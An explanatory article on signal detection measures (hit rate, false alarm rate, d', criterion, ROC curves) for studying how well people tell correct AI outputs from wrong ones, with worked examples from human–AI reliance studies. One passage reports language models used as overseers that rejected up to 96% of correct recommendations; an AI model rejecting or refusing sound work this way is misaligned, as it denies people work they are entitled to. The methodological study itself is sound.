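# Hit rate, false alarm rate and d' as measures of how well people tell correct from incorrect AI outputs

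## The four outcomes of judging an AI answer

Signal detection theory is a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is noisy. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint tones in background noise, and later how they tell old words from new ones on a memory test, or sick patients from healthy ones. Researchers who study how people use artificial intelligence now apply it to right and wrong AI answers. A student reading a chatbot's solution to a physics problem and a dermatologist reading a program's assessment of a mole both have to accept or reject an answer that may be wrong. How often they judge correctly depends on how well they tell right answers from wrong ones (their discrimination) and how ready they are to say "correct" (their response bias). Researchers use two proportions, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, to calculate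 a measure of discrimination, d' (read "d-prime"), and a measure of bias, the criterion c.

Signal detection theory took shape in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to *Acoustics Today* (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematics of ideal signal detectors there, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green developed it into a theory of human perception. Radar operators faced the same kind of decision when they judged whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft. An operator who reports every blip will never miss an aircraft, but that doesn't show that the operator can tell aircraft from noise.

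### The table and the two rates

An *output* is anything the AI produces for someone to judge, such as an answer, a prediction or a piece of advice. In the basic task, the researcher knows whether each output is correct, while the person judging it does not and responds "correct" or "wrong". There are four possible outcomes because the person can give either response to a correct output or to a wrong one.

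| | Person says "correct" | Person says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is incorrect** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false alarm here is a wrong answer that the person accepts, rather than a needless warning as in everyday speech. A miss is a correct answer that the person rejects.

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of correct outputs that the person accepts. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of incorrect outputs that the person accepts.

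H = hits / (hits + misses)

F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Each rate stays inside one row of the table. Someone who sees 50 correct outputs and accepts 40 of them has H = 0.80, however many incorrect outputs came along with them. Since the miss rate is just 1 − H and the correct rejection rate 1 − F, the two rates fully describe how a person performs on such a task, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out. They leave out only the mix of outputs. That is the *base rate*, p, the share of outputs in the set that are correct. With p in hand, two more familiar quantities follow:

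Acceptance rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Percent correct = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

A person can also accept an output by acting on it, without saying it is correct. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and counted following the AI's advice as acceptance. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 for these disagreements. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, but in only about 62% of disagreements (it disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%). The base rate therefore depends on which of the AI's outputs are being judged.

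### Why percent correct misleads

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 outputs. One accepts everything. The other checks each output and has a hit rate (H) of 0.85 and a false alarm rate (F) of 0.30.

| | Accepts everything | Checks each output |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (out of 900 correct outputs) | 900 | 765 |
| Misses | 0 | 135 |
| False alarms (out of 100 incorrect outputs) | 100 | 30 |
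| Correct rejections | 0 | 70 |
| Percent correct | 90% | 83.5% |

The reviewer who accepts everything scores 6.5 points higher than the one who checks, although only the checking reviewer catches any errors. The 90% is the AI's own accuracy. If the AI were right 60% of the time, accepting everything would score 60%, while the checking reviewer, with H and F unchanged, would score 79%. Accepting everything might still be the sensible policy when the AI is right 90% of the time, because checking rejects 135 correct answers. That depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which is a separate question from whether the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones.

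The same thing happened in the experiment that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes, where participants received advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. The outcome measure was "appropriate reliance", the share of trials on which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, which is the same as percent correct. It was 61.8% when participants saw only the AI's overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input, plus explanations. The higher score is not clear evidence of better judgement, because people followed the AI more often both when it was right (H rose from 0.678 to 0.774) and when it was wrong (F rose from 0.562 to 0.646). When an AI is right three times in four, following it more often raises the score. Following it every time would have scored 75%, higher than the average in any of the four conditions.

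Showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs limits the score for accepting everything to 50%, but response bias can still affect percent correct. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people taking a memory test with 25 old faces and 25 new ones. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, and gets 84% correct. The other says "old" much more freely, has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false alarm rate of 0.50, and gets 74%. If the theory's assumptions about the evidence hold, these two people discriminate equally well, and the ten-point gap is due entirely to response bias.

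### Why the hit rate or the acceptance rate alone is no better

WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, uses a memory test to show why the hit rate alone can mislead. One person has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Another has a higher hit rate, 0.75, but also a much higher false alarm rate, 0.24, so the higher hit rate doesn't show a better memory. Someone who says "old" (seen before) to every item has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1.00.

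The acceptance rate has the same defect, as an experiment with AI answers shows. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and participants judged whether it was correct. Four of the eight answers were correct. The problems were mostly too hard for participants to solve themselves, so they had to rely on whatever accompanied the answer, which varied by group. Three of the five groups are enough to show the defect.

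| What participants saw | H | F | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| The answer and the model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% |

Participants who saw the bare answer and participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted the same share of answers, 57.3%. A researcher who recorded only this share would miss that the first group accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, while the second group's two rates were about 21 points apart. Percent correct was 60.4% both for participants who saw the two-sided arguments and for those who saw the reasoning trace, but those who saw the reasoning trace accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. Each condition had only 25 participants,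 so each rate is based on about 100 judgements, and chance alone could produce gaps of seven points between conditions. Even if the gaps are due to chance, the figures show that two groups can match on overall acceptance or percent correct and still differ in how often they accept right and wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues call the quantity in the last column "false trust". It is easy to confuse with F because both concern wrong answers that people accepted. F is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, while false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust therefore depends on the base rate. If the participants who saw two-sided arguments had kept the same H and F with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their false trust would have fallen from 41% to about 7%.

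### What the task requires

All of this assumes that the researcher knows which outputs are correct, which is not a safe assumption for hard questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of AI models on very difficult questions. Correcting the faulty questions and answer keys raised the models' measured accuracy by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had been faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates real model errors from apparent errors caused by defective questions or reference solutions, or by automatic graders that reject a right answer written in a different but equivalent mathematical form.

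Mistakes like these in the answer key count against the person judging. If a fifth of the outputs on the "incorrect" list are actually correct, the checking reviewer from before, with H = 0.85 and F = 0.30, accepts that fifth at the rate of 0.85. The measured false alarm rate becomes 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.41, so the reviewer looks much worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, entirely because of errors in the key.

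One way round this is to generate both correct and false outputs for the study. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, took questions that already had reference answers, prompted two language models to write a correct response to each, and verified every response by hand. They then had the models write a false response to each question. Because every question has both versions, participants can't use the topic to guess which answers are false. However, errors written on request may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes without being asked to.

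The set must also contain both correct and incorrect outputs. With only correct outputs, F can't be calculated, and a person who accepts all of them may be an excellent judge or may simply accept everything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake". If a test counts only the errors people catch, a person can do well by distrusting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that tests of AI use place true but surprising statements beside the errors and count it as a mistake when a candidate changes them.

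Finally, the four outcomes require that people choose between only two responses. Many studies also offer "not sure", so the researcher must decide how to count those responses. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in small online teams and then judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI. About 16% of the judgements were "Not sure". The published rates keep these in the denominator, which treats them like "human" responses and gives H = 0.317 and F = 0.276. Excluding them gives H = 0.377 and F = 0.331.

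### A different question with the same arithmetic

In that study, a hit meant saying "AI" about an AI teammate, and a false alarm meant saying "AI" about a human. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses the same coding for faces. Each participant saw ten real photographs and ten AI-generated ones, and "AI" was the signal to detect. The formulas and symbols are the same as those for judging answers, so it is easy to apply a result from one literature to the other by mistake.

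Whether a machine wrote a paragraph and whether the paragraph is true are separate questions, though, and someone could be bad at guessing the author but very good at spotting mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that people could not tell AI teammates from human ones at a rate reliably above chance. We can't infer from this whether those people would have noticed an AI teammate getting something wrong. From here on, H and F refer to accepting correct and incorrect outputs, respectively, unless the text says otherwise.

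### From proportions to z

To turn H and F into a measure of discrimination, the theory converts them to another scale using the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The function Φ (the Greek letter phi) gives the share of the area under this curve that lies to the left of a point on the horizontal axis. Its inverse, z, converts a proportion to the matching point. Spreadsheets and statistics packages include both functions, and printed tables such as *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, from the US standards agency NIST, give the same values.

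| Proportion | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | −2.33 | −1.64 | −1.28 | −0.52 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |

Applying z converts the top row to the bottom row, and applying Φ converts the bottom row back to the top. The scale is symmetric around 0.50, so z(0.30) and z(0.70) differ only in sign. It also stretches differences near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 covers 0.25 units of z, while moving from 0.89 to 0.99 covers about 1.10. Proportions of exactly 0 and 1 have no finite z, which is a problem in small experiments. It also means that the reviewer who accepts everything, with H = F = 1, can't be placed on the scale. For the checking reviewer, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.30) is −0.52, and d' is the distance between them, 1.56.

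## How d' and the criterion separate discrimination from bias

The checking reviewer's d' of 1.56 is the z-score of the hit rate (0.85) minus the z-score of the false alarm rate (0.30). The justification for subtracting z-scores instead of the rates themselves is a model of how a person judges an output, in which d' and c are the two unknowns.

### The equal-variance model

In its standard form the model has four premises:

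1. Each output gives the person some amount of evidence that it is correct, and this amount is a single number on one scale.
2. The evidence varies from output to output and follows a normal curve, both for correct outputs and for incorrect ones.
3. The two curves are equally wide (they have the same standard deviation, and so the same variance), but the curve for correct outputs has the higher mean.
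4. The person has a threshold on the scale, accepts every output whose evidence exceeds it, and rejects the rest.

People can combine several clues into one number, the overall strength of the evidence. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of looking down a foggy street to judge whether someone is coming, using a faint outline, the sound of footsteps and a trace of perfume. Someone reading an AI's solution to a physics problem might likewise combine whether the units work out, whether the final number is plausible and whether the steps look familiar. The researcher sees only whether the person accepts the output, not the strength of evidence behind that decision.

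The evidence varies partly because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look excellent, and partly because the same reader is more alert at some moments than at others. Because the two curves overlap, no threshold can prevent every mistake. Under this model, a false alarm happens because the wrong answer looked good enough on that occasion, not because the reader guessed blindly.

Nobody can observe the evidence directly, so its unit and zero point can be chosen for convenience. As Landy notes, shifting or stretching the scale does not change the predicted response rates. The unit is usually the standard deviation that the two curves share. If zero is midway between the two means, correct outputs have a mean of d'/2 and incorrect outputs a mean of −d'/2, so d' is the distance between the means. The threshold, c, favours neither response when it is zero and favours acceptance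 when it is negative.

### Solving for d' and c

The hit rate is the share of the correct-output curve that lies above c, and the false alarm rate is the share of the incorrect-output curve that lies above the same point. For a normal curve with standard deviation 1, the share above c is Φ(mean − c), so

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Applying z to both sides removes Φ:

z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

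Subtracting the bottom line from the top one cancels c. Adding the two lines cancels d'. What remains is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The threshold contributes the same −c to z(H) and z(F), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel in H − F, which is why the subtraction has to be done on the z scale.

Landy gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal. The rates are 0.783 and 0.35, their z-scores are 0.784 and −0.385, and d' is 1.17. By the formula above, c is −0.20. Landy's criterion is 0.385 because it is measured from the mean of the lower curve instead of from the midpoint. The two versions always differ by d'/2. Both are called c, so comparing values across papers requires knowing which version each paper uses. In this example, the observer's slight bias toward saying "yes"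 gives a negative c by the formula above but a positive one by Landy's.

Another common index of bias is β (beta), the height of the correct-output curve at the threshold divided by the height of the incorrect-output curve there. The heights are proportional to exp(−(c − d'/2)²/2) and exp(−(c + d'/2)²/2). Dividing one by the other cancels the squared terms and leaves exp(c·d'), so

ln β = c·d'

Where the curves cross, β is 1 and ln β is 0. When d' is positive, ln β and c have the same sign but can differ greatly in size. Someone who accepts 80% of both correct and incorrect outputs has a c of −0.84, which indicates a strong readiness to accept, but an ln β of exactly 0, because d' is 0. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, an experiment on judging true and false information, uses ln β as its bias index, with negative values for people who readily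 say "true". On this index, a group that can barely tell true from false information will seem almost unbiased, however much of it they believe.

### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each judge a balanced set, half of it correct.

| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c | ln β | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | −0.82 | 70% |
| B | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74% |
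| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70% |

A and B discriminate equally well (their d' values differ by 0.01 only because the rates are rounded), but A accepts 70% of the set and B accepts 50%. A's β is 0.44, so evidence at A's threshold is about 2.3 times as common among incorrect outputs as among correct ones, and A accepts every output above that threshold.

A and C both score 70%, but for different reasons. If A became stricter and moved the threshold to zero, A would score 74% without learning anything new about the subject. C's threshold is already at zero, so C would need more knowledge, more time or better tools to improve. A manager who saw only the two scores couldn't tell that A needs different instructions and C needs training.

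d' is more familiar when converted to percent correct. With the threshold at zero, percent correct on a balanced set is Φ(d'/2), the highest of any threshold. Suppose instead that the person sees one correct and one incorrect output side by side and picks the one with more evidence. The difference between two independent pieces of evidence has a standard deviation of √2, so the person picks the correct output with probability Φ(d'/√2).

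| d' | Best possible percent correct, balanced set | Picks the correct output of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

### The ROC curve

Each reviewer can be plotted as one point on a graph with the false alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Suppose d' stays at 1.28 while the threshold falls. When the threshold is very high, the reviewer accepts nothing and the point is in the bottom left corner. As it falls, both rates rise, and the point climbs steeply at first, then more gradually towards the top right corner, where the reviewer accepts everything.

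| Threshold c | F | H | Percent correct, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 59% |
| 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 74% |
| −0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 70% |
| −1.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 59% |

The path is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. B and A both sit on it, with A further up and to the right. C sits on a lower curve. If C loosened the criterion until F reached A's 0.50, C's hit rate would be only 0.85, against A's 0.90. When d' = 0, the curve is a straight diagonal from bottom left to top right. As d' increases, the curve moves closer to the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0. The area under the curve equals the chance of picking the correct output from a pair, about 82% for A and B and 77% for C.

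The slope of the curve at any point is β. At A's point the slope is 0.44, so loosening the threshold slightly would raise A's hit rate by less than half as much as the false alarm rate. At B's point the slope is 1, so loosening the threshold slightly would raise both rates about equally. This is why B's threshold gives the best score on a balanced set.

On a balanced set, points with the same percent correct lie instead on a straight line parallel to the diagonal of the same graph. A and C are both on the line H = F + 0.40. Treating them as equally good means assuming that loosening the threshold always raises H by exactly as much as F. Under the normal model, that is true only around c = 0.

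### Zero and negative d'

When d' is 0, the two curves coincide and H equals F at every threshold. The person may accept 20% of outputs or 80%, but accepts the same share of correct and incorrect ones.

A negative d' means that the person accepts incorrect outputs more often than correct ones. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, where adults watched 12 videos and labelled each speaker a liar or a truth-teller, a negative score means mistaking liars for truth-tellers and truth-tellers for liars. Small negative values are usually noise, since about half of people with no discrimination will score below zero by chance. A large negative value can mean that the person is responding to a real difference between right and wrong answers, but in the wrong direction. Suppose a reviewer trusts long, detailed answers, and the wrong answers in this set happen to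 be longer. If H = 0.40 and F = 0.70, d' is −0.78, and reversing every response would make it +0.78. Before concluding that a participant has reversed a real cue, a researcher should rule out errors such as mixed-up response buttons or swapped labels in the data file.

### What "separates" means

If the four premises hold, d' and c separate discrimination from bias in the sense that moving only the threshold shifts z(H) and z(F) by the same amount and leaves d' unchanged. A training course can still easily change both d' and c. The value of d' depends on both the reviewer and the outputs being reviewed, so the same reviewer will have a higher d' on a set with more obvious errors.

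One pair of rates can't show whether the model's premises hold. As Landy points out, the data supply two numbers and the model has two unknowns, so every pair of rates between 0 and 1 fits some d' and c exactly. Testing the model requires several pairs of rates from the same person. A researcher might ask for lenient judgements in one block of trials and strict ones in another, then check whether both pairs fall on the same ROC curve.

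Landy also cites experiments in which people's thresholds shifted within a block of trials. Such shifts can look like poor discrimination. If A's threshold varied from one output to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5, that variation would add to the variation in the evidence, and A's measured d' would fall to 1.28/√1.25, or about 1.15, even though A saw the same evidence.

The value of c can also change when the person's policy has not, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two means. Suppose a reviewer starts with d' = 1 and c = 0, then learns to recognise good answers. Correct outputs now produce one more unit of evidence, while incorrect outputs and the threshold stay where they were. H rises from 0.69 to 0.93 and F stays at 0.31. The formulas give d' = 2 and c = −0.5, which looks like better discrimination plus a new readiness to accept. On Landy's version of the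 criterion, which is measured from the incorrect outputs, the criterion has not changed. The scale has no fixed zero, so we can't tell from the two rates which description is right. In a case like this it is safer to report H and F alongside c and say which rate changed.

### Whether percent correct gives the same ranking anyway

In lie detection experiments, people see or hear true and false statements and call each one a truth or a lie. Believing a true statement is the counterpart of accepting a correct AI output. Researchers have usually scored people by percent correct. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 of these experiments from five countries, with 2,349 people and 32,776 judgements, and found that percent correct was almost perfectly correlated with the signal detection measure of sensitivity. This is good evidence that the choice between the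 two measures hardly matters for these lie detection data.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, had already found a correlation of .988 between percent correct and d' across 207 groups of participants. They had expected d' to reveal differences between studies that percent correct missed, and it didn't. Nor is this special to lies. In *BRAND*, a database on how well people recognise brands and logos, H − F correlated with d' at .98 for brands and .97 for logos, and the main analyses left d' out. (On a balanced set, H − F ranks people in exactly the same order as percent correct.)

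Under the model, using z-scores adds little to the simple difference H − F when d' is small and c is near zero, and lie detection meets both conditions. When d' is small, H − F is approximately d' multiplied by the height of the standard normal curve at c. That height barely changes near the middle, falling from 0.399 at c = 0 to 0.394 at c = −0.15. The groups in Bond and DePaulo's review judged about 56% of statements true, which corresponds to a c of roughly −0.15, and their mean d' was only 0.24. The best percent correct that anyone could reach with that d' is 54.79%, and the average was 54.45%, so bias reduced accuracy very little.

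Near chance, d' also rises almost linearly with percent correct. The conversion table in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) gives a d' of 0.20 for an unbiased score of 54%, 0.51 for 60% and 1.05 for 70%, so each percentage point adds about 0.05. Each point adds much more near the top of the scale, where going from 90% to 95% raises d' by 0.73, or about 0.15 a point.

Even where the rankings agree, percent correct leaves out much about how people judge. Bond and DePaulo found that groups that did better on lies tended to do worse on truths (a correlation of −.53), and they attribute this mostly to differences in threshold. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes a competitive game in which 51 adults took turns arguing for opinions they did or did not hold while the others judged them. The judges got 54.1% right, close to the average in the wider literature.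 But they called only 46.7% of statements true, so they leaned towards suspicion, whereas most groups lean towards belief. The reanalysis of 14 experiments also found that raw and signal detection measures of bias diverged, even though the accuracy measures agreed. One possible reason is that the raw measure, the share of statements people accept, depends on discrimination as well as on the threshold. With c fixed at −0.64, someone with a d' of 0 accepts 74% of a balanced set, and someone with a d' of 3 accepts 59%.

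The near-equivalence does not hold when people differ a lot in bias, as A and B do. Wright and colleagues note that it also fails when the set is unbalanced. Changing the share of correct outputs would not change d' for A or C, but it would change A's score. If 90% of the outputs were correct, A would score 86% and C would still score 70%. If 30% were correct, A would score 62% and fall behind C.

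Percent correct and d' can also disagree when rates are near 0 or 1, as *Collinear features impair visual detection by rats* (2011) notes. On a balanced set, a person with H = 0.99 and F = 0.40 scores 79.5% and has a d' of 2.58. Someone with H = 0.85 and F = 0.15 scores higher, at 85%, but has a lower d' of 2.07. In the rat experiment, the two measures led to the same conclusions. The researchers preferred percent correct because the animals' reward always rose with it and did not always rise with d', a reason that applies to people too. Percent correct on a realistic set of outputs shows how many decisions came out right. It is not a measure of discrimination, though, and Zloteanu and Vuorre, in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, warn against treating it as one.

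A high correlation across many studies also does little to prevent error in any single comparison. Most experiments compare two conditions, and a new interface or a warning label may well change how readily people accept outputs. If one condition had 100 reviewers like A and the other had 100 like B, each judging 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, the groups would discriminate equally well, yet the four-point gap in percent correct would be more than six standard errors. A larger sample would make the wrong conclusion, that one group discriminates better, look more certain.

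Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, tested how well such measures separate sensitivity from bias, using thousands of simulated memory experiments. They gave two conditions the same true sensitivity but different biases, and counted how often each measure showed a significant difference in sensitivity. A sound measure should show one about 5% of the time. Percent correct, H − F and d' all did so too often under many of the settings. d' loses its protection against bias when the evidence doesn't fit the model, for instance when one curve is wider than the other.

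## Deciding what counts as the signal

d' and c can be calculated from any pair of rates, so what they measure depends on which responses the researcher counts as hits and which as false alarms. Researchers who study people working with AI make this choice in three ways.

| | Acceptance coding | Error coding | Case coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A correct output | An incorrect output | A property of the case itself, such as a picture being fake |
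| Hit | Accepting a correct output | Flagging an incorrect output | Saying "fake" about a fake picture |
| False alarm | Accepting an incorrect output | Flagging a correct output | Saying "fake" about a real picture |
| Negative c | Readiness to accept | Readiness to flag | Readiness to say "fake" |

Acceptance coding and error coding describe the same judgements from opposite sides, so anyone can convert one into the other. Case coding measures how well a person judges the case itself with an AI's advice, which can change even if the person's ability to tell good advice from bad stays the same.

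### Accepting correct outputs or flagging errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating errors as the signal in human oversight, because an overseer's job is to catch them. Response bias is then the tendency to report an error. Laws and ethical guidelines now demand such oversight for AI systems in high-risk uses. Langer et al. also count unfair outputs as errors, so a researcher has to choose a standard of fairness before counting any output as unfair. Two researchers with different standards could get different values of d' from the same responses.

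Berger and colleagues build on this proposal but use acceptance coding, so a negative c means a tendency to accept advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* keeps error coding for its tests of AI use, so false alarms include changing a true statement and refusing or cancelling a task that breaks no written rule.

Flagging an output is the same as not accepting it. In error coding, then, the hit rate is 1 − F and the false alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − x) = −z(x),

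d' (error coding) = z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) = z(H) − z(F) = d'

c (error coding) = −½[z(1 − F) + z(1 − H)] = ½[z(H) + z(F)] = −c

The checking reviewer has H = 0.85 and F = 0.30 in acceptance coding, which become a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.15 in error coding. d' is 1.56 in both, but c changes from −0.26 to +0.26, and the other bias index, ln β, also changes sign.

Mixing up the two codings can reverse a finding. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied five language models, rather than people, as overseers of another AI's recommendations. Each recommendation, such as a restaurant, either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one, and the evidence of the violation was always visible. The researchers varied the detail in the accompanying account of the AI's supposed checking. They worried that a thorough-looking account would make the overseers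 gullible, but the overseers still rejected 99% to 100% of the flawed recommendations. In the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. Chen and colleagues use error coding, so this model ended up rejecting 96% of the correct recommendations. A reader used to acceptance coding would mistake this extreme suspicion for extreme gullibility.

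### The case as the signal

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply case coding. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Saying "present" when the theme was there counted as a hit. Some participants worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 outputs calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller argue that a recommendation mixes two questions the person faces, whether the theme is there and whether to trust the AI.

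Their results show the mixing. People working alone were reluctant to say "present" (c was about 1.16). In the three conditions where the AI gave a recommendation, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, while d' did not differ significantly between conditions. Here c measures readiness to say "present", so a lower c does not by itself show greater trust in the AI. If the AI recommended "present" more often than these participants would have chosen it alone, following some of its recommendations would lower c. Following an AI that recommended "present" less often than they would have chosen it would have raised c, even if people trusted that AI just as much.

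The d' of case coding has a similar problem. With only two possible answers, a person gets a case right by following correct advice or by rejecting incorrect advice. The share of cases they get right is therefore pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), the formula for percent correct, with p as the AI's accuracy. If the person is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the hit rate is this share and the false alarm rate is 1 minus it, so

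d' (case coding) = 2z[pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

This depends on how often the AI is right, unlike d' in acceptance coding. The two reviewers from earlier, one who accepts everything and one who checks each output, show how much difference the AI's accuracy makes.

| | d', acceptance coding | d', case coding, AI right 90% of the time | d', case coding, AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | No finite value (H = F = 1) | 2.56 | 0.51 |
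| Checks each output | 1.56 | 1.95 | 1.61 |

With case coding, as with percent correct, someone who accepts every AI output will score higher than someone who checks them if the AI is right often enough. Case coding is the right choice for testing whether an AI's help makes people better at classifying pictures or diagnosing moles, but it can't show whether they know when the AI is wrong.

### Advice on images

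Peters and Scharlau (2025) published enough detail in *Interacting with fallible AI* to compare the codings in one experiment. Their 131 participants classified 216 images without help, then classified them again on a later day with advice from a supposed AI. Some sorted geometric forms into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. The researchers made up the advice, and about 80% of it was correct.

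In case coding, the average d' for classifying the images rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. It was 2.46 when the advice was correct and 0.28 when it was incorrect, so the advice influenced people. But participants classified 79.3% of the images correctly, and copying every piece of advice would have given 79.7%, so the d' of 1.83 alone doesn't show that anyone could recognise incorrect advice.

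For acceptance coding, the published counts give three pairs of hit and false alarm rates. The table applies the usual formulas to everyone's pooled judgements, which tends to understate d' because people differ.

| What counts as acceptance | Correct advice (H) | Incorrect advice (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the same answer as the advice | 0.855 | 0.452 | 1.18 | −0.47 |
| Switching to the advice after first disagreeing | 0.742 | 0.346 | 1.05 | −0.13 |
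| Having already given the same answer in the first session | 0.664 | 0.332 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

(The switching rates come from the counts that Peters and Scharlau split by instruction. In their table for the whole sample, the "yes" and "no" columns for switching are transposed, which makes people seem to switch more often to wrong advice. Their text reports the opposite.)

The bottom row greatly weakens the apparently good evidence in the top row that people could tell correct advice from incorrect advice, with some readiness to accept both. In the first session, before anyone had seen any advice, people's answers matched 66% of the correct advice and 33% of the incorrect advice that they would later receive. These rates reflect only their own accuracy, because a person who is right about two thirds of the images will agree with about two thirds of the correct advice and one third of the incorrect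 advice without looking at it. That alone gives a d' of 0.86.

### Agreement and judging the AI right

People can give the same answer as the AI without judging it to be right. They may have reached the answer independently, or they may doubt the AI but have no better idea. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates an "agreement fraction", how often people's answers match the advice, from a "switch fraction", how often they adopt the advice after first disagreeing. It measures appropriate reliance only in cases where people first disagreed with the advice, because the other cases do not clearly show reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, also argues that how often people match the AI doesn't show how its advice influenced them. Twenty of those studies used a sequential design, in which people make more than one decision on a case.

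Counting switches removes the agreement that existed before the advice, but it makes the selection of cases depend on the person's own mistakes. When there are two possible answers, people initially disagree with correct advice only on cases they first got wrong, and with incorrect advice only on cases they first got right. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the first answer also came from an earlier day. People sometimes change their minds when they look at a difficult image again, and every participant received advice in the second session, so we can't know how many of the switches would have happened without advice.

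Working out the answer alone is a legitimate way to check an AI, and often the best one. Someone who does it well can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but it is hard to say where that discrimination comes from. If a person has some evidence of their own about an image and leans towards accepting the AI's answer, then in the equal-variance model c is negative but d' stays at the value that the person's own knowledge supports. A study needs a d' above that level to show that people have learned something about *when the AI is wrong*. The rise from 0.86 to 1.18 might be a sign of such learning. It might also come from practice, since people had already seen the images, and those who sorted forms could do more training trials before the second session.

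Peters and Scharlau acknowledge that they did not directly measure how participants assessed the advice. A study could do this by asking participants on each trial whether the AI's answer is correct, possibly before they give their own classification. Participants would still draw on their own knowledge of the images, so the comparison with unaided performance would still be needed.

### A warning to be sceptical, and a run of bad advice

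The experiment mainly tested whether encouraging distrust helps. All participants were told that the AI was generally good but made some errors. Half were also told that its errors can be obvious to humans, that human intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Peters and Scharlau expected this group to do better, but its d' for classifying images rose by 0.85 with advice, compared with 0.89 for the group with neutral instructions. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, the one with geometric forms in the laboratory, showed the expected benefit.

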